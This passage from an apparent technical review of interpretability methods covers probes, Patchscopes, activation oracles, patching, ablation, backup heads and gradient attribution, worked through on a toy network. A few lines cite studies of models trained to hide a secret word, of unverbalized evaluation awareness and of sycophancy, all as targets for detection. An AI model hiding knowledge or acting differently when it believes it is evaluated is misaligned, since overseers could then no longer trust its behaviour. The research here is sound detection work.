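When c = e = +1 this gives 1.5, which equals y. It also equals y on the other three rows, because b is zero there, so the readout predicts the output perfectly. But its weight on h2 is zero, so it would be the same whatever h2 contained, even though a probe can read c from h2 without error.

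The omission matters if something changes h1. If we set h1 to 0 and leave h2 and h3 at 1, the readout falls to 0.5, but the backup switches on and the network still outputs 1.5.

Training the readout does not guarantee a correct prediction for the altered state. Since h1 and h2 are equal on every normal input, any vector of the form (k, 1 − k, 0.5) reproduces y exactly on those inputs. With k = 0.5, the readout weights h1 and h2 equally, as the probe for c did, and predicts 1.0 for the altered state, which is also wrong.

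### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* uses the language model itself to translate an activation into words. Barez and colleagues give this prompt as an example:

cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?

The experimenter runs the model on a prompt that sets up a pattern of repetition and replaces the activation at its question mark with the one under study. The next token should then name whatever the activation represents. Other prompts can elicit more than a name. For example, an experimenter might insert the activation for "United Kingdom" into a prompt about a country's largest city and see whether the model answers "London".

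This can reveal information that no linear readout would find. But the layers after the insertion do their own computation, so "London" may come from them and not from the inserted activation. The insertion may also put the model into a state unlike any that occurred in training, which can distort the answer.

Scoring can also make the method look better than it is. Experimenters often insert the activation at each layer and count a success if any of the outputs contains the right answer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Patchscopes on fictional people whose favourite things had been assigned at random. It scored 24% for sports and 27% for board games, but 0% for food. They suspect the higher scores were luck, since there are few sports and board games to choose from and Patchscopes gets many attempts.

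### Decoders trained to answer questions

Another approach is to train the decoder for the job. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the originals' activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own state s at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

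s′ = s + ‖s‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, some were yes/no classifications, and the rest were requests for up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations.

In one test, the target models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. The word did not appear in the text, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so it must have got some information from the activations.

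Outside such tests, oracles have been harder to use. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles gave vague answers, and confidently false ones when asked for specifics. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers in those tests were too generic to check.

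### Where the answer came from

Even a correct answer may be weak evidence about the target model's internal state, because the decoder is a capable language model that can recover the input text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues devised several controls for this problem, using a decoder trained on an earlier question-and-answer dataset.

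One way to test a trained decoder is to compare it with a model that doesn't receive the activations. Researchers did this by giving an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question. On six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% this way, the same as the trained decoder. Ministral 8B averaged 68% without activations, compared with 61% for the decoder.

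A separate model reconstructed the input text from the activations, and an ordinary Llama answered the questions from that reconstruction. This method matched or beat the trained decoder on four of the six question types, so high scores on this benchmark don't require anything beyond the input text.

A decoder should be tested on facts that only the target model has learned. In one study, researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people. The decoder named the right country 72% of the time when people's names fitted their countries, 3% when the attributes were shuffled, and 0% when the names and attributes were invented. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the decoder's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the target had learned.

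**One test is to use a decoder that knows more than the target.** They also trained a decoder on the invented facts and gave it activations from a target model that had never seen them. The decoder answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the facts could not have come from the target.

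Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles. Accuracy was 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 and about 14% on open models, where an untrained decoder scored 5%. So the oracles read some facts from the activations, though they miss most of them on the open models.

Other controls address biases in the decoder's answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options in case the oracle is biased toward the last one mentioned. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, but the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits gave an AUROC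 of 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed. This raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded four fifths of the questions. The filter removes unstable guesses, but it would not remove a stereotype that the decoder supplies every time.

An oracle's failure to mention something is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a particular word. In the clearest case, a general oracle recovered the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 35% for oracles trained on models hiding that word. Probes could still decode the word inside the oracles that failed to report it.

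### When two readouts agree

Readouts can mislead in many ways, so an obvious check is to compare one with another. In their study of written reasoning, Li, Yang and colleagues compared the logit lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 reasoning steps from three models. They counted a model as committed to the correct answer when the logit lens gave that answer's token a probability above 0.3.

| | Middle layers | Final layers |
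|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only the logit lens indicates commitment | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Only Patchscopes indicates commitment | 24.4% | 23.8% |

A tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in each of four further comparisons.

Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it misses some commitments but rarely indicates one that isn't there. Their results fit that conclusion, but at the middle layers they would also fit a lens that never indicated commitment. That is plausible because in most of their Llama 3.1 8B settings, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability came in the last 13% of layers. Counting the steps on which both methods indicate commitment separately from those on which neither does would show whether the lens ever indicates it at the middle layers.

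They also treat their main result, that internal commitment and the written answer agree on 61.9% of steps, as a lower bound, but missed commitments could raise or lower the figure. If the lens misses a commitment before the answer appears in the text, it hides a mismatch, and if it misses one afterwards, it creates a false one.

When two readouts agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them, such as the logit lens's assumption that early and late layers share a format. Agreement is weaker evidence when the readouts have a lot in common, as they do here, because all three read the same activations and finish with the same unembedding matrix. In the toy network, (1, 0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) agree on every normal input, yet they treat h2 differently and both fail when h1 is zero. The agreement rates also don't explain why only Patchscopes found the answer at some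 steps. The lens may have missed it, or the extra computation in Patchscopes may have produced it.

Agreement between readouts doesn't show that the model uses what they find. To test that, Li, Yang and colleagues removed the answer token's direction from the activations and let the model continue. In the most affected setting, this changed whether the final answer was correct in 55% of cases. That setting had only 20 problems, and they reported whichever of four removal strengths, from 1 to 10, changed the answer's probability most. A strength of 1 removes the component along that direction, while a strength of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. At a strength of 10, one model produced only fragments of the answer word.

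## Activation patching and ablation: which components change the output

Probes and lenses only read activations, whereas patching and ablation change them. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Repeating either test across many components maps where an effect arises, but the result depends on the prompts, the replacement value and how the rest of the model responds.

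### One patching experiment

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, used patching to study how Llama-3-8B-Instruct tells a consequence from a contrast. Their sentences came in pairs:

- John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam.
- John studied hard, yet he was ___ to pass the exam.

The model has to fill the blank with "able" or "unable". Both sentences have the same number of words, which helps match positions between them. The experiment takes three runs.

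1. Run the "so" sentence (the source) and store its activations.
2. Run the "yet" sentence (the base) and record its output.
3. Run the "yet" sentence again, but at one layer and token position overwrite the activation with the stored one. Later layers compute as usual.

The metric is the logit difference, LD = logit("able") − logit("unable"). Dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs gives a normalised effect:

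effect = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the source run's value. If LD is −2 in the base run, 3 in the source run and 1 after the patch, the effect is 3/5 = 0.6. The experimenter repeats the patched run for every layer and position of interest. This is slow in a large model, so researchers often use gradient approximations instead.

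Replacing the attention output at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in early and middle layers but not in later ones. At the last token, replacing the residual stream had little effect until about layer 15 of 32, where it flipped the answer. We would expect this pattern if attention carries the relation between the clauses to the end of the prompt by the middle of the network. Flips in the last few layers would not show where the model decides, because the logits depend only on the last token's residual stream. Inserting the source prompt's state after the final layer therefore reproduces its answer however the model reached it.

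The choice of prompts also limits what the experiment can find. If a component has the same activation in both runs, replacing it changes nothing, even if the model relies on it heavily. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can reveal components that handle the leader's identity, but not components that only represent that the answer should be a country.

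A pair can also differ in too many ways. In the sentences about John, "so" always goes with "able", so a patch might carry only a learned link between those two words. Bhattacharyya and Wein therefore added sentences with the reverse pattern, such as "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team." They also changed the right answer by negating the verb while keeping the conjunction the same, and patching gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the patch carries only a link between two words.

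### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

A patch can go in either direction between a *clean* prompt, which produces the behaviour, and its *corrupted* partner. *Denoising* tests sufficiency by putting a clean activation into the corrupted run, while *noising* tests necessity by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are asymmetric. Suppose a component C produces the right answer from two inputs, A and B.

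| | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Behaviour fails |
| C needs either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect |

A sweep in one direction can therefore miss components that the other direction finds.

In another of their examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient, because its clean activation already reflects the information the head copied. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover "Prize" because "Peace" is still corrupted. A sufficient component may therefore be only the last step of a longer mechanism.

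A component may still carry relevant information even if patching it leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for teaching these methods to non-experts, patches activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" and treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". That inference would be wrong in the first row of the table, where A carries information that C needs, but restoring A doesn't change the output while B remains corrupted.

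Authors also use the labels differently. A diagram in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), links corrupted-into-clean patching with sufficiency and with either/or structures, the reverse of Heimersheim and Nanda's usage. Reporting which run supplied the activation is safer than relying on the label.

### Four edits to the toy network

The table shows what four edits do to the toy network when c = e = +1. As before, the backup is b = h2(1 − |h1|) and the output is y = h1 + b + 0.5·h3. The unit h3 stays at 1 throughout.

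| Edit | h1 | h2 | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Replace h1 with −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Set h1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Replace h2 with −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Set h1 and h2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Replacing h1 with −1 is a noising patch from the input c = −1, e = +1. The network outputs −0.5 on that input, so the normalised effect is exactly 1, and the output follows the value of c that h1 carries. Setting h1 to 0 tests whether the network can work without h1, and it can because the backup supplies the missing 1.

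Replacing h2 tests whether the output follows h2 while h1 is working normally, and it does not. Setting both units to 0 tests how much the two copies of c contribute together, which is 1.0 of the 1.5.

All four results are correct, and they conflict only if someone shortens them to "h1 matters" or "h1 does not matter".

### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation needs a replacement value, and there are three common choices.

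**Zero ablation** tests what happens if the component adds nothing. But training has adapted the later layers to the component's usual output, so zero is not a neutral value for them.

**Mean ablation** replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset. This keeps whatever the component contributes on every prompt and removes what is specific to the current prompt.

**Resample ablation** replaces the component's activation with its activation from another prompt, the donor, which is often chosen at random. It measures how much the output depends on the activation having come from the original prompt. The inserted value is one the model really produces, but the result depends on the donor. *The Hydra Effect* used 15 donor prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them, so a single donor would have been unreliable.

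These choices can give conflicting answers. Over the toy network's four inputs, h1 averages 0, so mean ablation is the same as zero ablation and leaves the output at 1.5, which suggests that h1 contributes nothing. Resampling sets h1 to +1 half the time and −1 the other half, which lowers the average output by 1.0, to 0.5. The results differ because the backup is fully active when h1 is 0, a value h1 never takes on a real input.

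Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacement values on a single scale. Let a be a neuron's activation on a prompt, a′ its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with v gives a *dose* of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose λ of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has the value 5.5 on a true statement and 4.5 on a false one. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives λ = 2(5 − 0)/(4.5 − 5.5) = −10. This moves it ten times as far past the midpoint as the false statement would, rather than removing its signal about truth.

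Mean ablation moves activations close to the midpoint on average, but it still makes a large change for prompt pairs with a small contrast. In each case, the size of the change depends on the data rather than on the experimenter's choice.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching with matched prompts, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal states. But it can still put the model in a state that no input produces. In the toy network, replacing h1 with −1 gives h1 = −1 and h2 = +1, which never occur together, though each value is normal on its own.

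### Total effects, direct effects and paths

The *total effect* of a patch is the change in the output when later components can change in response. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when the experimenter freezes every other component at its recorded value. Setting h1 to 0 has a total effect of 0 (see the table). If we also freeze b at its recorded value of 0, the output is 0.5, so the direct effect is −1.

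Applying the logit lens to a transformer component's output approximates the component's direct effect, provided the normalisation stays fixed. McGrath and colleagues compared this measure with resample ablation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that was recalling facts. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the logit lens measure predicted. They had expected it to do more, because ablation also removes the component's output from the input to later layers. The two measures were poorly correlated outside the late layers.

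*Path patching* isolates one route at a time. To test the route from h1 to b, we compute b with h1 set to 0, which gives b = 1. We then run the network normally but insert that value of b. The output is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, an effect of +1. The direct route has an effect of −1, so the two effects cancel. In a real model, path patching can distinguish a head that acts through another component from one that acts directly while the other component merely adjusts.

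Researchers often measure components one at a time and combine the results into an account of the whole mechanism. This assumes that each component's effect stays the same when other components change, which isn't true in the toy network. Replacing h2 with −1 has no effect when h1 is 1, but it lowers the output from 1.5 to −0.5 when h1 is 0.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that single-site patching generally cannot test this assumption, because it never tries the combinations that would reveal a difference. The paper's test adds two runs, both of which change the upstream component. One run holds the downstream component at its clean value, and the other holds it at a replacement value.

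Kadu and colleagues applied this to two connected heads in GPT-2 small's well-studied circuit for choosing between two names. In the median run, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was unresolved. The usual assumption seems to hold, at least for this pair.

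### Backups and counterweights

When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in Chinchilla, a later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted token's logit, a response called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. One earlier explanation was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might train it to compensate for missing parts. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

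Backup components can compensate enough to hide the importance of the components removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing three heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 small changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Also removing the eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each remaining head's ablation effect with and without the main heads, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. In the toy network, zeroing h2 has no effect while h1 is present but lowers the output by 1.0 once h1 is removed. Zeroing an irrelevant unit would have no effect in either case.

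This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact model. When the researchers started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed. The method finds backups only for main components that someone has already identified.

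Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backup components are inactive until another component is removed. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later component always subtracts 40% of that contribution. Removing the first component lowers the logit by only 0.6, because the later one no longer has anything to subtract. This looks like repair, but no backup has switched on. They call the later component a *counterweight*.

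To distinguish backups from counterweights, one experiment varied the strength of one or two central neurons in each of four models judging statements true or false, and measured the contributions of 81 later units. A backup's contribution should stay flat and then rise when it switches on, while a counterweight's should change linearly. For 68 units, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the central neurons' strength, and 52 of those units opposed the central neurons. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested showed a linear change, and all seven were counterweights.

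This is good evidence that some apparent repair is ordinary opposition that an ablation makes visible. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights elsewhere is unknown. Gong and colleagues' ranking works under either explanation, because it only requires a component's effect to grow.

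Layers also often counteract each other when nothing is ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. Weakening a layer in those models leaves the next layer with less to cancel. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

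A component with a small total effect may still contribute substantially in normal operation. Measuring its direct effect, or ablating it together with other components, may give a very different result.

### Metrics that hide effects

A patch may also change the model in a way the metric doesn't capture. Probability is less sensitive to logit changes near 0 and 1. In a choice between two answers, if the logit difference is −1, adding 2 raises the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73%, but if it is 5, adding 2 raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%. Accuracy is even less sensitive because it depends only on the top answer. If ten components each contribute a little, removing any one may leave the top answer unchanged, and all ten will appear irrelevant.

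Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference for exploratory work because components add to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits roughly add up. However, a patch that damages the model can look like a partial recovery. Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A damaging patch may leave the model with no preference, a difference of 0. The patch has then closed (0 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.5 of the gap between the runs, as if it had restored half the behaviour. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell.

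### Finding an effect and choosing where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the place where patching locates a fact in a model is also the place to edit it. The tests used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall.

To locate a fact, Hase and colleagues used *causal tracing*, a form of denoising. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations in a few adjacent MLP layers and measures how much of the probability returns. To edit a fact, they used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer.

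Tracing did not identify the best place to edit, since edits were not generally more successful at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

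ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there may have been little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation on average, and adding the tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The largest gains came when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that tracing uses.

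They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds activations that carry a fact during a run, whereas editing requires a layer where a change will override the fact, and many layers can work. In the toy network, setting h3 to −3 likewise lowers the output to −0.5, the value it would have if c had changed sign, although h3 contains no information about c.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) later found that a successful edit can also seem to confirm a location without establishing it. The study started from the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Shifting these heads along simple directions computed from their activations made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads usually did not, which looks like strong evidence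 that the chosen heads are special.

Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set. With these edits, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of fine-tuning across the whole model. They also tested 24 heads picked at random, one at a time, and five matched the whole-model result.

The first comparison had shown only that a particular editing method suited the chosen heads. The study shows that a successful edit at one place is weak evidence unless the best edits elsewhere fail, but it doesn't test patching, because the heads were chosen using probes.

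### When real behaviour offers no matched pair

The experiments so far relied on short prompts that researchers could alter one word at a time. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same methods to an agent that browses live websites. At each step, the agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a task, a summary of the page, its recent actions and a list of available actions. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that was not on the list, often one involving a "Search" box that the page did not have.

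Aghzal and colleagues needed pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect to patch between steps where the model chose a valid action and steps where it invented one. Their recorded steps differed in website, task and history, so they tried to build pairs by taking a valid step, deleting the chosen action from the list and running the model again. Only 38% of these deletions led the model to invent an action. At the next step, the model chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the two runs were usually on noticeably different pages. Swapping activations between later steps would therefore no longer have isolated a single difference.

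Next they used noise, as in causal tracing, on steps where the agent had invented "Search". The probability of "Search" was 0.325 after they corrupted the action list, compared with 0.672 after they corrupted the task description. The list matters, but this result doesn't show what about it leads the model to invent a search box.

Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 recovered 0.36 of the lost probability. This is probably less informative than it looks, because layer 27 is the model's last layer, and restoring the state there at the position where the model makes its prediction would undo the corruption whatever its source.

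In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before, so when the list was corrupted it could recover that value from its history in the prompt.

Searching for responsible components did not work much better. Amplifying single MLP layers tenfold could make valid actions invalid, but it often produced strings such as "VA R-1000000000" rather than the failure under study, in which the agent invents plausible buttons.

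The best of many joint interventions tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLP layers. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Adding a direction taken from a probe corrected up to 85% and broke 7%, though much of this effect disappeared when the researchers changed the format of the action list. As with editing facts, the more effective intervention did not show which components or inputs had caused the failure.

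The study covers one fairly small model and one kind of failure, and the component results might be weak because the mechanism is more distributed. There is also no matched pair, which a better search over components would not fix. The 38% of deletions that produced an invented action can be used for a comparison within that one step, if the researcher fills the gap in the list so that token positions still line up. Any result would apply to failures that occur when a valid option disappears, and the agent may invent buttons on other pages for a different reason.

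## Gradient attribution: fast estimates of which parts matter

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component, which soon becomes impractical. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues note in *AtP* (2024). Gradient methods estimate all of these effects at once from the slope of the output, but some of the estimates are badly wrong.

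### Three meanings of "attribution"

Researchers use the word "attribution" for three different calculations, and Bhattacharyya and Wein used all of them in their study of "so" and "yet".

*Input attribution* scores the tokens of the prompt by their effect on the output. One study used SHAP, which averages the change in output from adding a feature to different combinations of the others. It found that "so" pushed the model towards "able" after a positive verb such as "studied", and that "yet" had the same effect after a negative verb such as "breaks".

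*Component attribution* scores internal parts, such as heads, neurons or the connections between them. Here the researchers estimated the effect of patching each connection and kept those with the largest estimates.

*Direct logit attribution* applies the logit lens to every component's output. With the final normalisation held fixed, this splits a logit difference into one term per component:

logit("able") − logit("unable") = Σᵢ (w_able − w_unable) · oᵢ

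Here oᵢ is component i's output at the last token, and w_able and w_unable are the unembedding matrix rows for "able" and "unable". In Llama-3-8B, several attention layers, including 2, 3 and 8, tended to push towards "unable" whatever the right answer was.

The terms take little compute and add up exactly, but they measure only direct effects, so they leave out anything a head contributes by passing information to a later head. In the toy network, b contributes 0 on every normal input, so the split misses the backup, as the direct readout did.

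### Attribution patching

*Attribution patching* is a form of component attribution that approximates exact patching. Let M(a) be the metric on the base prompt as a function of one component's activation a. Exact patching measures M(a_source) − M(a_base). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces M with a straight line that has the same slope at a_base:

M(a_source) ≈ M(a_base) + (a_source − a_base) · ∂M/∂a

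Subtracting M(a_base) from both sides leaves the estimate:

estimated effect = (a_source − a_base) · ∂M/∂a

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train the network, saves computation because it finds the derivative of M with respect to every activation in one backward pass. One run on each prompt gives all the activation differences, and one backward pass on the base prompt gives all the derivatives. Each additional component then requires only an inner product.

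*Edge attribution patching* does the same for the connection from a component u to a later component v. It multiplies the change in u's output by the slope at v's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small.

The slope measures local sensitivity, meaning how fast the metric changes when the activation moves slightly. Multiplying it by the full difference between the two activations predicts the effect of a large change, and the prediction is exact if M is linear between them. In the toy network, y depends on h3 only through the term 0.5·h3. Replacing h3 = 1 with −1 gives an estimate of −2 × 0.5 = −1, and the exact patch also gives −1.

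The estimate fails for h1. At c = e = +1, with h2 and h3 at 1, the output is

y = h1 + (1 − |h1|) + 0.5

For any h1 between 0 and 1, this equals 1.5, so the slope at h1 = 1 is 0. Attribution patching predicts that replacing h1 with −1 will change the output by −2 × 0 = 0. The exact patch changes it by −2, from 1.5 to −0.5. So h1, the unit that controls the output, gets the same score of 0 as h2, which normally has no effect.

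The zero is correct as a measure of local sensitivity. Lowering h1 from 1 to 0.9 leaves y at 1.5 because the backup makes up the difference.

### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients* replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the straight line from one value to the other:

effect = (a_source − a_base) · ∫₀¹ M′(a_base + t(a_source − a_base)) dt

Here M′ is the slope ∂M/∂a. If only one component moves, this formula gives the exact patching effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. As h1 goes from 1 to −1, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 2 for the second. The average slope is 1 and h1 changes by −2, so the effect is −2 × 1 = −2. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging the slope at a few points.

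Following a separate path for every component would take most of the compute that exact patching needs. Hanna and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), instead blends the token embeddings of the two prompts. It runs the model on five blends and averages the slopes for all connections at once. Unlike plain attribution patching, EAP-IG can use the KL divergence between the patched and original predictions as its metric. Plain attribution patching takes the slope at the unpatched run, where this divergence is at its minimum and its slope is therefore zero.

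Blending the inputs moves every component at once, though, while patching changes only one. In the toy network, sliding c from +1 to −1 moves h1 and h2 together. The slope with respect to each is 1 − |c|, which averages ½ over the path, so each unit scores −2 × ½ = −1. The exact patches give −2 for h1 and 0 for h2, so the scores add up to the right total but assign half of it to h2, the idle backup.

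In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching across six tasks, always higher than plain EAP scores did. But their total error was not consistently smaller, and plain EAP better reproduced exact patching's ranking of all connections. EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50 connections, which matter most when the aim is to find candidates.

Another option is to take a single slope halfway between the two activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that this gave an estimate close to the exact effect of replacing the whole state near the output.

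### How large the errors are

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported an early test in which attribution scores for connections explained only 27% of the variation in exact patching effects (R² = 0.27). The scores also tended to be about twice as large as the exact effects. For one badly overestimated connection, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved toward its source value, so the initial slope exaggerated the effect.

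Underestimates do more harm, because a researcher may never look at a component with a low score. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes.

One cause of error in gradient estimates is saturation. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in a query or key, but replacing the whole query may change the weight a lot. The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

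The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. In the toy network, the slope at h1 is +1 along the direct route and −1 through the backup. To reduce this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the sizes of the estimates. Blocking the backup leaves a slope of +1 and an estimate of −2, which is correct here.

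Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take a more general approach and estimate the next term of the Taylor expansion. Write δ for a_source − a_base and H for the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the slope itself changes:

exact effect = δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. One extra backward pass gives the second term without computing all of H. The remainder can grow with the cube of the patch's size, so for large patches a multi-step version splits δ into equal steps and corrects the estimate at each step.

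They compared these estimates with exact patching in five model families, from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing the right name, completing a fact and giving a later year than the one in the prompt. For some of these comparisons, the table shows the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
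|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too costly |

"Too costly" means about 25 GPU-days per task, since this version of integrated gradients follows a separate path for each head.

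The five-step correction nearly removed the error for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but it hardly helped with facts. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to curvature in the network downstream of the patched component. Correcting only for a neuron's own activation function produced errors above 750%, which is strong evidence against a purely local explanation. But curvature does not obviously explain the errors that remain with integrated gradients. This method averages the slope along a component's path, so its estimate must approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. For names in Pythia-410M, its error was still about 18.8% with around 40 steps. Either the metric changes too sharply for that many steps to capture, or the estimates differ from the exact measurements in some other way.

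The toy network has the first of these problems. Its slope jumps at h1 = 0 and is constant on either side, so the second derivative at h1 = 1 is zero and the one-step correction adds nothing. Sampling the slope at five steps gives 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2, for an estimate of −1.6.

The second-order term can also help identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the original estimate and flag components with a high ratio. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. On the name task in GPT-2, the method flagged a head that ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

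### Testing the candidates

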